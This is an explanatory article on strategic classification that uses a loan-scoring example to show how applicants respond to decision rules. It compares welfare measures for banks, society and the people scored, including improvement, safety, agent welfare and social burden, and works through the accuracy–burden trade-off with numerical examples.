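# Balancing accuracy, social benefit and fairness to individuals when a decision rule changes the people it scores

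## What happens when a decision rule changes the people it scores?

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies often use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, hire, admit or help. The model learns from records of past cases and gives each new person a score, which the institution acts on. Many people have both a reason to improve their scores and some means of doing so. Podimata, in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a 2025 overview of the field, mentions loan applicants who open extra credit accounts before they apply, and university applicants who retake tests or switch schools to raise their class ranking. Once enough people have done this, the institution is scoring a population that differs from the one in its records. The study of such rules and how people respond to them is called *strategic classification*.

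A bank that grants personal loans will serve as the example. For each applicant it has a list of *features*, written x. In a public dataset that many researchers use, the features include monthly income, the debt ratio, the number of open credit lines and credit utilisation, which *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) defines as the total balance on cards and personal credit lines divided by the total credit limits. The bank wants to know the *label* y, which is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if not. Because it cannot see the label when it decides, it computes a *score* f(x) between 0 and 1 and lends if the score reaches a *threshold*, say 0.5. The bank can only estimate the true probability that a person with features x will repay. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) writes this probability as h(x), and it measures the applicant's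 *qualification*. The literature calls the bank the *decision-maker* and the applicants *agents*.

### The order of play

The standard model of this situation comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury commits to a rule. Contestant sees the rule and may then alter their features, which takes money or effort. Economists call a game with this order a Stackelberg game. Jury can predict Contestant's reply and choose the rule with that reply in mind. The paper's example is school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates with a child's success at school, so a school might want to use it to select students, but parents who hear of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

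In this game, the bank first deploys its score. Applicants learn something about the score, perhaps from a rejection letter or from friends who applied before them. Each applicant weighs the benefit of a better score against the money, time and trouble of changing, then decides whether to change. The bank then scores the features it now sees. In the model all this happens at once, though Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that loan applicants may need years to learn how best to react.

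The cost of moving from features x to features x′ is c(x, x′). The *best response* x\* is the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′). A common choice is to let the cost grow with the square of the change. Kehrenberg and colleagues defend this choice using income as an example. A second job brings in a little more without much difficulty, but a large increase is out of reach for most people. The cost is infinite for a feature that nobody can change, such as date of birth.

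### How far people move

Some invented numbers show what the model implies. Let the bank look at two features only, income and open credit lines, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4 × income + 0.2 × credit lines.

Suppose the effort of changing is the sum of the squared changes. An applicant who raises income by d gains 0.4d in score and spends d² in effort. The gain minus the effort is largest when a small further rise would add equally to both, so 0.4 = 2d and d = 0.2. The same reasoning gives a rise of 0.1 in credit lines. In general, an applicant with features x moves to x* = x + w/2, where w is the list of slopes. If the effort is a times the sum of the squared changes, the move is w/(2a). Xie and Zhang set a to 5 in their synthetic data, so with a linear score their agents would move by a tenth of the slope.

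The formula no longer contains the applicant's starting point. Ruth starts with income 0.2 and credit lines 0.3, which gives her a score of 0.34. Omar starts with 0.6 and 0.5, which gives him 0.54. Both raise income by 0.2 and credit lines by 0.1, and both scores rise by 0.10. If the bank raised the constant from 0.2 to 0.3, everyone would score 0.1 higher but make the same changes as before. If it halved the weight on income, the change in income would halve too. Applicants' behaviour therefore depends on the slope of the score, not its level. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, derive the same result for a wider family of quadratic costs, including those where work on one feature makes another easier or harder to change.

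This holds when people value every bit of extra score, but not when they care only about being accepted or rejected. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, rejection counts as −1 and acceptance as +1, so Contestant moves only if the move costs less than 2, and never when the rule already accepts them. Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.5 and a loan is worth 0.15 to each applicant. Omar is already above the threshold and does not move. Ruth can reach it at a cost of 0.128, so she moves just far enough to do so. An applicant at 0.30 does not move, because reaching the threshold would cost 0.20. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) shows that under several cost functions, the people who move form a band just below the threshold.

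Xie and Zhang use the smooth version and interpret f(x) as the probability of a favourable decision, so people naturally want to increase it. In their experiments, however, the decision depends only on a threshold of 0.5. An applicant who knew the threshold would have little reason to behave as the formula predicts. The smooth response suits people who do not know the threshold, or whose interest rate depends on the score.

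### Improvement and gaming

The example so far does not specify whether a higher score means a better borrower. Suppose that income makes repayment more likely and the number of credit lines has no effect on it, so that h(x) = 0.2 + 0.5 × income. Suppose also, more realistically, that opening a credit line takes only a quarter as much effort as an equal change in income. Applicants then raise credit lines by 0.4 instead of the earlier 0.1.

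| | Income | Credit lines | Score f | Qualification h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, before | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Ruth, after | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Omar, before | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Omar, after | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Ruth's score goes up by 0.16. Half of the increase comes from income and is *improvement*, a change that raises her true qualification. The other half comes from new credit lines and is *gaming*, a change that raises only the score. She now reaches the threshold with a 40 per cent chance of repaying. The same rule produced both effects because it puts weight on both features, and she puts effort into whatever raises her score.

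Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated this with 1,000 borrowers drawn from the public credit data. They treated income and the debt ratio as causal features, meaning that a change in them changes the chance of repayment, and utilisation, open credit lines and real-estate loans as non-causal. When the simulated borrowers responded to the score, their scores rose by 0.095 on average and their qualification by 0.001. In a parallel simulation of law school admissions, where both features counted as causal, score and qualification each rose by 0.081. Much of this contrast comes from the set-up, because Xie and colleagues decided which features were causal and assumed that a unit of effort shifts the non-causal credit features two to four times as far as the causal ones.

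Utilisation shows how hard the sorting can be. A borrower can lower it by paying off a card, which reduces their debt, or by getting a higher limit, which does not. The bank sees the same number either way. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models this difficulty using the example of a classroom. A student can raise a test mark by studying or by cheating, and a homework mark by studying or by looking up the answers. The teacher sees only the marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if a student can get better marks by shifting effort from studying to something else, no sensible grading scheme will make the student study. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the marks is enough to do so.

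Gaming also has the advantage of being faster than real improvement. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024) observe that borrowers who repay their debts wait a while before their credit scores go up. Someone who needs a card now may prefer one with instant approval.

Knowing which features are causal is not enough for the bank to tell whether a rule will encourage gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a counterexample in which the rule uses only a by-product of the true quality, yet people improve, because changing the by-product together with its underlying cause is easier than changing the by-product alone. For example, someone who wants a certificate may find that the easiest way to get it is to learn the material. The bank therefore also needs to know how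 hard it is for people to make each change. The paper also proves that a general method for finding rules that encourage improvement could be used to discover which variables cause which, a notoriously hard problem in statistics.

Miller and colleagues' argument applies to Xie and Zhang's framework, which assumes that when people change their features, their chance of being qualified changes exactly as h does. Miller and colleagues call this the strongest possible causal assumption. Under it, gaming means changing features in a way that leaves h the same. But Xie and Zhang estimate h by fitting a neural network to recorded data, in which correlations need not be causal. If careful borrowers happen to hold more credit lines, the fitted h will rise with the number of credit lines, and opening a new card will count as improvement even if it doesn't make the borrower more qualified.

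### How much people know about the rule

A strict best response requires the applicant to know the score for every possible combination of features, which banks rarely publish. Xie and Zhang assume instead that people know the rule only near their own features, and measure this knowledge by an *information level* K. A person with level K knows the score's derivatives up to order K at their own features. They use these to approximate the whole score with a Taylor expansion, and respond as if the approximation were the true score.

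With K = 1, the person knows the local slope of the score, so they know which changes would help and by how much. They extend that slope in a straight line. With K = 2, they also know how the slope changes as they move, so they extend a curve instead. K = 1 is enough for the linear score above because its slope is the same everywhere.

Now let the bank favour applicants with a moderate number of credit lines and mark down those with many:

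f(x) = 0.155 + 0.4 × income + 0.5 × credit lines − 0.5 × (credit lines)².

At Ruth's starting point, the score is still 0.34 and the slopes are still 0.4 and 0.2. With K = 1, she makes the same changes as before, raising credit lines from 0.3 to 0.7, and expects a score of 0.50. But the benefit from credit lines peaks at 0.5, and at 0.7 it is the same as at 0.3. She scores 0.42, with all of the gain coming from her income and none from the new accounts. With K = 2, she can tell that the benefit is shrinking, so she raises credit lines only to about 0.43 and scores 0.44. Omar is already at the peak, so he leaves his credit lines unchanged in both cases.

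Xie and Zhang prove in general that people with level K can be sure of finding the true best response only if the score is a polynomial of order K or lower. Most scores in use are not polynomials. Logistic regression, a standard tool in credit scoring, gives an S-shaped curve that no finite K captures exactly. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used something close to K = 1 without the name. In its model, people take a step along the local slope of the score, changing only the features they can change.

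Other models of ignorance have people infer the rule from limited information. In Bechavod and colleagues' model, people use the scores of friends and acquaintances, so they learn nothing about features that don't vary within their circle. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, they estimate the rule from a sample of cases. Both models assume that people reason correctly from this information. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested that assumption in a user study and found that participants tended to underestimate the weight of the most important feature and overestimate that of the least important one, more so when there were many features or the weights were very unequal. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) adds loss aversion and distorted judgements of probability to its model of how people respond.

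People can also ask a chatbot how to raise their scores. Xie and colleagues had three OpenAI models, which had no access to the rule, advise simulated applicants. In hiring, following GPT-5's advice raised scores by 0.312, against 0.273 for the theoretical response, partly because the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth. In lending, the models' advice raised scores by at most 0.010, against 0.095 for the theoretical response. GPT-5 told borrowers to cut their debt and use less of their credit, while the theoretical response put most of its effort into real-estate loans. A borrower who follows common sense can therefore make quite different changes from one who follows the slope of the score, and nobody has yet measured which of them real applicants resemble. K is best read as an assumption about people that a bank would have to check against its own customers.

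### From protecting the rule to asking what it does to people

In the original game, Jury's payoff is accuracy, which Hardt and colleagues measure against Contestant's features before the change, so a move can fool Jury but never make Contestant better qualified. This assumption suited their test data, spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, since a spammer who rewords a message is still a spammer. It fits a student or a borrower less well, and later researchers dropped it. Podimata sorts the work since then into three strands: how to make rules robust to gaming, who bears the burden of such rules, and when people genuinely improve. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues included all of this in a broader theory of predictions that alter what they predict, with credit scoring as a test case.

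Xie and Zhang's calculation combines how accurate the rule is for the decision-maker, how people's responses to the rule change the population's qualifications, and how far the score under-rates individuals.

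## How is each party's welfare defined and measured?

Xie and Zhang use one formula for the decision-maker, two for society and one for the people the rule scores. In these formulas, E is the average over the population, D(x) is the decision about a person with features x (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), and min(a, 0) equals a when a is negative and zero otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | In words |
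|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker welfare | E[u(D(x), y)] | The average value to the bank of its decisions |
| Agent improvement | E[h(x\*) − h(x)] | The average change in people's true chance of repaying after they respond |
| Agent safety | E[min(h(x\*) − h(x), 0)] | The same average, with every rise set to zero |
| Agent welfare | E[min(f(x) − h(x), 0)] | The average gap between score and true chance, with every over-rating set to zero |

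In the first formula, u is the value of a decision to the bank, given whether the person would repay. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, decision-maker welfare equals accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. Xie and Zhang use this version in their experiments. Improvement and safety together make up what they call social welfare. Safety and agent welfare can never rise above zero, so zero is the best possible result for both. A safety of zero means that nobody became less qualified, and an agent welfare of zero means that the rule under-rates nobody.

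### Four loan applicants

Suppose that a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5, and that four people apply.

| | True chance h(x) | Score f(x) | Decision | Chance the decision is right | True chance after responding h(x\*) | Change | Under-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.2 | 0.3 | Reject | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Karl | 0.4 | 0.3 | Reject | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mei | 0.6 | 0.5 | Accept | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
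| Tomas | 0.9 | 0.9 | Accept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.5 | | 0.725 | 0.575 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Ines has a 20 per cent chance of repaying, so the bank's decision to reject her is correct with probability 0.8. Expected accuracy averages 0.725 across the four applicants. Improvement is 0.05, because the gains of Ines and Karl outweigh Mei's loss. Safety includes only Mei's loss of 0.1, or −0.025 averaged over the four applicants. Agent welfare is −0.05, because the score is 0.1 too low for both Karl and Mei.

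Mei ended up worse off even though she was trying to raise her score. Perhaps the score rewards real-estate loans, so she took one out, and the repayments now take up part of her monthly income.

### What a decision is worth to the bank

Accuracy treats a bad loan and a missed good customer as equally serious errors. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) describe a wider family of measures that give weight c to accepting an unqualified person and 1 − c to rejecting a qualified one. Accuracy is the case where c is one half. If the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold is c.

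For a lender, c is likely to be well above one half. If the bank earns 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults, c is 0.8. Its average profit is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 from lending to Mei and 0.5 from lending to Tomas. A profit-seeking bank would therefore turn Mei away, which raises its profit per applicant from −0.125 to 0.125 but lowers its accuracy from 0.725 to 0.675.

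Xie and Zhang's utility u could use these amounts, and they state that their analysis extends to other utilities. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, by Estornell, Chen and colleagues, uses expected profit, with zero for every rejected applicant. Accuracy is still the usual measure in the field, however. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences outside healthcare, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy.

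Accuracy can also serve as a measure of everyone's welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that maximizing accuracy amounts to assuming that each person benefits from a correct prediction, and that all these benefits count equally. The first assumption suits a medical diagnosis, which the patient wants to be right. It suits a loan less well, because Ines gets no money even if the bank was right to refuse her. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, replace the second assumption by weighting accuracy by its value to each user.

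Measured welfare also depends on timing. Xie and Zhang define decision-maker welfare as what the bank receives immediately, before anyone responds. Suppose the responses lift Ines and Karl to a score of 0.5 and leave Mei and Tomas above the threshold. The bank now lends to all four, and its expected accuracy is the average of their new chances of repaying, 0.575. The applicants are better qualified on average than before, but the bank makes more mistakes. The reported figure of 0.725 doesn't reflect this because it is calculated before the responses.

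Much of the literature therefore measures accuracy after people respond to the rule. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the decision on the changed features with the person's original label, which would give 0.525 here. That comparison fits gaming, where the label stays the same, better than it fits improvement. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) also aims for accuracy after the response. Its training method beat the alternatives, but the resulting models wrongly rejected some people.

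### Accurate decisions and accurate scores

A bank can make the best possible decisions even with wrong scores. In the example, replacing every score with the true chance of repaying would not change any decision, because each person's score is already on the same side of 0.5 as their true chance. Accuracy would stay at 0.725, even though Karl and Mei would no longer be under-rated.

A further complication is that Xie and Zhang define f as a chance of acceptance but apply a threshold in their experiments. Under the definition, each decision is a lottery. Take Mei, who has a 0.6 chance of repaying. If the bank accepts her with probability f, it is right with probability

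0.6 × f + 0.4 × (1 − f) = 0.4 + 0.2 × f.

If an applicant has a 0.6 chance of repaying, the bank's decision is correct with probability 0.6 if it always accepts her and 0.52 if it accepts her with probability 0.6. A lottery that matches an applicant's true chance of repaying is less accurate than the better of always accepting or always rejecting her, unless that chance is exactly 0, one half or 1.

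Bankers who want the score itself to be right need a different measure. Xie and Zhang train their rules with *cross-entropy*, also called log loss. The loss for one person is −log f(x) if they repay and −log(1 − f(x)) if they do not, so a confident score that turns out wrong produces a large loss. For Mei, the expected loss is 0.673 at a score of 0.6, 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.984 at 0.9. At a score of 1 it is infinite, because she has a 40 per cent chance of not repaying and −log(0) is infinite.

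| Scores for the four applicants | Accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 | Accuracy if f is the chance of acceptance | Cross-entropy | Agent welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 (the bank's rule) | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.560 | −0.05 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 (the true chances) | 0.725 | 0.635 | 0.543 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.725 | 0.725 | infinite | −0.15 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | infinite | 0 |

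f = h is the single best rule only under cross-entropy. With a threshold, it is one of many equally accurate rules. With a lottery, the most accurate rule instead gives everyone a score of 0 or 1, and it badly under-rates Ines and Karl.

Statisticians call a loss with this property *strictly proper*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory, which began with weather forecasters. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit the score. The Brier score, as it is now called, is also strictly proper, and it gives 0.19 for the bank's rule and 0.1825 for the true chances.

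Flores and colleagues use thresholds to explain why a bank should pay for accurate scores even if they don't improve its current decisions. The Brier score equals the average cost of mistakes over all values of c from 0 to 1, if the decision-maker always sets the threshold at c. Cross-entropy averages over the same range but puts more weight on the extremes, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Accurate scores are therefore useful to a bank that does not yet know its threshold or expects to change it. With a threshold of 0.55, for instance, the bank would reject Mei if it used its own rule but not if it used the true chances.

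Xie and Zhang treat f = h as the rule that serves the decision-maker best. This is correct for cross-entropy. It is also correct for accuracy with a threshold, though many other rules do equally well. It is incorrect for the lottery in their own definition of f. It is also incorrect in their synthetic data, where h is not the probability of being qualified because they label a person qualified whenever h is at least 0.5. Someone with h = 0.6 is always qualified, so the score with the lowest cross-entropy is 1, not 0.6.

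The choice of loss matters even more when the bank cannot reproduce h. Xie and Zhang use logistic regression for f and a neural network for h, so f is unlikely to match h exactly. Waghmare and Ziegel note that strictly proper losses all give the perfect forecast the best expected score but may rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data.

### Improvement and safety

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) judged rules by how qualified people become before Xie and Zhang did. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, they define welfare as the average true quality of the population after everyone has responded. Their "gain" is welfare minus the average before anyone responded, which is the same quantity as Xie and Zhang's improvement. For the four applicants, it is 0.575 − 0.525 = 0.05.

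Haghtalab and colleagues consider a planner who cares about the whole population. A government, for example, might regulate insurance premiums so that people take up preventive care, and judge the policy by how healthy the country becomes. A bank, by contrast, profits from an applicant's improvement only if it later lends to that applicant, and a competitor may do so first.

Bechavod and colleagues use a similar measure but define social welfare as the sum of each group's average improvement, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Suppose 900 people in one group each gain 0.02 and 100 people in another each lose 0.05. Xie and Zhang would report the average over all 1,000 people, a gain of 0.013. Adding the two group averages instead gives a loss of 0.03.

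Earlier papers also address safety. *From Predictions to Decisions*, by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), proposed a way to train rules that protect it, and Bechavod and colleagues study it under the name "do no harm". By their definition, a rule does no harm to a group if the group's improvement is not negative. In their linear model, this also protects individuals, because everyone in a group moves by the same amount and gains or loses equally. When the score or h is curved, the group test no longer protects individuals. If Ines and Mei are in one group and Karl and Tomas are in the other, each group improves by 0.05 on average, so the rule passes the test even though Mei is worse off. Xie and Zhang's safety measure includes her loss because it removes each person's gains before averaging.

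The safety value still does not show how the harm is distributed. A value of −0.025 could mean that one applicant in four lost 0.1, as here, or that all four lost 0.025. There is also no obvious way to weigh safety against improvement. Xie and Zhang add the two corresponding losses when they train a rule, so a person whose qualification falls is counted twice in the total and everyone else once. This is a defensible way to protect people from harm, but it is a value judgement, and they could as easily have chosen a different weight.

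Improvement also does not depend on where on the scale a gain occurs. Ines's rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is the largest in the example, but she is still more likely to default than to repay. Karl's rise is half as large and brings him to even odds. If the goal is for people to get loans they can repay, the average change in qualification is at best an indirect measure of success.

### Counting qualified people who are accepted

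Lv and colleagues measure social welfare more directly, as the number of truly qualified people whom the rule accepts after they have responded. Their formula is

W = Σ 1(yᵢ ≥ y_th) × 1(s(xᵢ′) ≥ θ).

Each 1(…) equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero if not. The first condition is that person i is qualified, and the second is that their score after responding reaches their group's threshold θ. A person adds one to W only if both conditions hold.

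The paper is about institutions that impose a fairness constraint on their rule, such as equal acceptance rates for men and women, and must decide how much to tell applicants about it. Lv and colleagues prove that in their model W is lower when the institution hides the constraint than when it publishes it, because some qualified people try to meet the wrong standard and fall short of the real one. They propose telling applicants which constraints are possible and letting them infer from repeated decisions which one is in force.

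Before anyone responds, the bank in the example accepts Mei and Tomas, and the expected number of qualified people it accepts is 1.5. If all four people reach the threshold after responding, that number is 2.3 using their new chances of repaying, or 2.1 using their old ones. The definition doesn't specify which of these numbers to use.

W and improvement can change independently. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.95 and leaves the score unchanged, nobody gets a loan and W is zero, but improvement remains 0.05 because people in Xie and Zhang's model respond to the slope of the score. If the bank instead accepts everyone regardless of their features, every qualified applicant gets a loan, but improvement is zero because nobody has a reason to change. W subtracts nothing for loans to people who will default, so the bank's losses would have to be counted separately.

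Lv and colleagues cite both Haghtalab and colleagues and Estornell and colleagues for their definition, but neither of those papers measures welfare by counting acceptances. In Estornell and colleagues' model, the socially minded institution wants as many people as possible to prefer real change to lying, for example to take a second job rather than invent one. Lv and colleagues also subtract a term for people's effort from W in one theorem, though their definition of W has no such term. A proof that a policy raises "social welfare" in one of these papers therefore doesn't show that it raises welfare as the others define it. For example, publishing a fairness constraint might raise W without making the population better qualified.

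### Agent welfare

Xie and Zhang justify their fourth measure by arguing that a lender cannot accept everyone, but each applicant can reasonably expect a score that does not underestimate them. They also worry that an institution might underrate people on purpose to make them try harder.

The easiest way to maximize agent welfare is to give everyone a score of 1, which brings it to zero, its best possible value. Safety is also perfect, because nobody changes anything when every score is the same. However, accuracy is only 0.525 and there is no improvement. Xie and Zhang show this rule in a figure as an example of optimal agent welfare. The rule would be useless to a bank, so the measure makes sense only alongside others.

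Agent welfare also depends on the score, not the decision. Karl and Mei are both under-rated and each contribute −0.1, but Mei gets her loan and Karl does not. Karl would have been below the threshold even with a correct score, so neither of them lost a loan by being under-rated. It could still cost them money if the bank used the score to set interest rates. Ines's score is too high, so she contributes zero, although a loan she cannot repay could do her lasting harm.

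None of the four measures includes the effort that people spend, although effort determines how far people move in the model. Ruth, the applicant from the earlier example who raised both her income and her number of credit lines, spent effort worth 0.08 to gain 0.16 in score. Half of that effort went into credit lines, which did not improve her chance of repaying. A rule that led her to the same income without the new accounts would save her 0.04 in effort, but it would not change any of Xie and Zhang's measures of social welfare.

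Xie and Zhang deliberately left effort out of their measure of agent welfare. An existing measure, the *social burden*, is the expected cost that a qualified person must bear to be accepted, but Xie and Zhang argue that effort need not be a burden when it makes people better qualified. Their argument is reasonable for Ruth's income but much less so for her credit lines. Estornell and colleagues instead define each person's welfare as the value of acceptance minus the cost of real change and the expected cost of being caught lying. This is welfare in the usual economic sense, whereas Xie and Zhang's measure is closer to a standard of fair assessment.

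### The need to estimate h

In the example, the true chances of repaying are given. A real bank has to estimate them, and some measures depend on these estimates more than others. The bank can check accuracy against past repayments, at least for the people it lent to. To measure improvement and safety, it needs h(x\*), people's chance of repaying after they respond to a rule that may not yet be in use. To measure agent welfare, it needs each person's true chance of repaying, but its records show only whether they repaid.

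A small error in estimating a person's initial chance of being qualified can change whether a rule appears safe. If Mei's true initial chance was 0.5, not 0.6, her qualification never fell. Safety then rises from −0.025 to zero, improvement from 0.05 to 0.075, and agent welfare from −0.05 to −0.025. Accuracy falls by 0.025, from 0.725 to 0.70, which is a small fraction of its value, but a change of the same size eliminates the safety loss and halves the shortfall in agent welfare.

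Safety and agent welfare both discard positive values, so errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low do not cancel out. For example, a bank's scores may be exactly right while an auditor's estimate of h is 0.1 too high for half of the applicants and 0.1 too low for the other half. The first group's scores then seem 0.1 too low, while the second group's seem 0.1 too high and count as zero. The auditor reports agent welfare of −0.05, even though the rule under-rates nobody.

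That amount is not negligible, because Xie and Zhang report agent welfare of about −0.05 to −0.10 for several training methods on the German Credit data, a public dataset of 1,000 cases, 800 of which they used for training. Some of that shortfall may come from the neural network that stands in for h. If the auditor in the example halved the error to 0.05, measured agent welfare would improve to −0.025 without any change to the rule.

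## Does a rule that resists gaming cost qualified people?

A bank that expects applicants to inflate their scores can raise its threshold to compensate. If gaming typically adds 0.1 to a score, the bank can require 0.6 instead of 0.5. The people it wanted to keep out then fall short again, but so do honest applicants who score between 0.5 and 0.6, and they must either game as well or go without a loan. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) proved that, under certain assumptions, whenever the bank gains accuracy by anticipating gaming, it also makes it harder for qualified people to get accepted.

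Their model keeps the order of play from Hardt and colleagues' game and its assumption that every response is gaming. If an applicant with a 40 per cent chance of repaying makes their file look like those of people with a 60 per cent chance, their own chance is still 40 per cent. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, so nobody spends more than 1 on it. Accuracy means the share of decisions that are correct after applicants have responded.

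### Social burden

The *individual burden* of a rule is the least that a person would have to spend for the rule to accept them. It is zero for anyone the rule already accepts. The *social burden* is the average of this amount over qualified people only:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ], where the minimum is over all features x′ that the rule accepts.

The measure covers the cost to people of being accepted, whereas Xie and Zhang's agent welfare concerns how far the score underrates them. It includes this cost for everyone who is qualified, even those who would find it too high and give up. Milli and colleagues chose it partly because it therefore does not depend on how people actually behave, and they doubt that real people respond optimally. They leave out unqualified people because a loan can harm someone who will default, so making such loans easier to obtain is not clearly a benefit.

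### Why more accuracy means more burden

The proof by Milli and colleagues relies on the assumption that the cost of a change depends only on how qualified a person looks before and after it. Moving to features that go with an equal or lower chance of repaying costs nothing. Moving to a higher chance has a cost, which rises with the target and is greater for people who start lower. They call such costs *outcome monotonic*, and the intuition is that paying back loans is harder than going bankrupt.

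Under this assumption every rule, however complicated, works like a threshold on h(x), the chance of repaying that goes with features x. A rejected applicant looks for the accepted features that take the least effort to reach, which are the ones with the lowest chance of repaying, τ. Someone whose own chance is above τ can switch to those features with no effort. Everyone else needs some effort to reach τ and gains nothing by going further. The rule therefore accepts the same people, with the same effort, as a rule that accepts anyone with h(x) of at least τ. If a bank demands an excellent record from nearly everyone but accepts one type of applicant with a 30 per cent chance of repaying, its threshold is in effect 0.3.

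If nobody responded to the rule, the most accurate threshold τ would be 0.5. Once people respond, a threshold of 0.5 also accepts some people whose true chance of repaying is below 0.5. Lowering the threshold would only add more people who are likelier to default than to repay, so only a threshold above 0.5 can improve accuracy. Raising the threshold never makes it easier for anyone to be accepted, so it cannot reduce the burden.

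If accuracy has changed, the average cost of acceptance for qualified people must rise. The bank is turning away some people it used to accept, and acceptance now costs those people more. In the model, every applicant has some chance of repaying, so some of the people turned away are qualified, and their extra cost raises the average.

Accuracy peaks at the threshold that a person with even odds of repaying finds only just worth reaching.

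### An example with numbers

Suppose applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that looking better costs 4 per unit of h. Since acceptance is worth 1, nobody will pay for a rise of more than 0.25. With a threshold of τ, the bank ends up lending to everyone whose true chance is at least a = τ − 0.25. Its accuracy is then 0.5 + a − a². People with a high chance are over-represented among those who repay, with density 2h, so the social burden is

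B = ∫₀^τ 4(τ − h) × 2h dh = (4/3)τ³.

| Threshold | Lowest true chance that gets a loan | Accuracy after responses | Share of qualified people who get a loan | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6875 | 94% | 0.167 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.734 | 86% | 0.326 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.5625 |
| 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.734 | 61% | 0.893 |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 raises accuracy from 0.6875 to 0.75 and more than triples the burden. At 0.75 the bank lends to exactly the people it would have chosen at a threshold of 0.5 if nobody could game. But applicants with a true chance between 0.5 and 0.75, a quarter of the total, now spend 0.5 each on average to get a loan they could have got at the lower threshold without spending anything.

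Much of the burden in the last column is effort that nobody makes. At a threshold of 0.75, qualified people make an average effort of 0.146 each. The rest is the effort that those who gave up would have needed to make. A qualified person whose features suggest a 10 per cent chance adds 2.6 to the total before averaging, although they lose only 1 by going without the loan. Milli and colleagues discuss an alternative measure that avoids this problem, the average value of acceptance minus effort among qualified people. In the example, it falls from 0.854 to 0.604. They show that the trade-off holds for this measure too.

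### How far to raise the threshold

A threshold of 0.875 is worse than 0.75 for both the bank and qualified applicants, so only thresholds between 0.5 and 0.75 are worth considering. As the threshold rises within that range, accuracy improves by less and less for each added unit of burden on qualified applicants. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.625 achieves three-quarters of the accuracy gain of going to 0.75, with two-fifths of the extra burden.

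Milli and colleagues argue that an institution should usually choose a threshold between the two extremes, and that earlier research had looked almost only at those extremes. In one of their examples, an aid organisation uses a model to decide where help should go after a disaster. A high threshold would place a heavy burden of proof on people in need, but a low one would let people who don't need help use up scarce supplies. They also suggest that an institution could start at the lower end and raise the threshold gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a new rule.

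The most accurate threshold also depends on the bank committing to its rule in advance. Suppose instead that the bank keeps adjusting its threshold to the features it sees, while applicants keep adjusting to the threshold. Applicants who game end up bunched at the threshold, and the bank has no reason to reject them as long as at least half repay. In the example, at least half repay when the threshold is 0.625 or higher, so any threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 can persist as what economists call a Nash equilibrium. Milli and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the most accurate threshold is always the highest of these equilibria, so all the others impose a lower burden.

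### Ways around the trade-off

The result depends heavily on the cost assumption, under which it takes no effort to exchange one set of features for another with the same chance of repaying. The quadratic cost in the example of Ruth and Omar violates this assumption, because Ruth's new credit lines took effort but did not change her chance of repaying. With costs of that kind, the proof no longer applies, because the burden depends on which features the rule rewards as well as on how strict it is.

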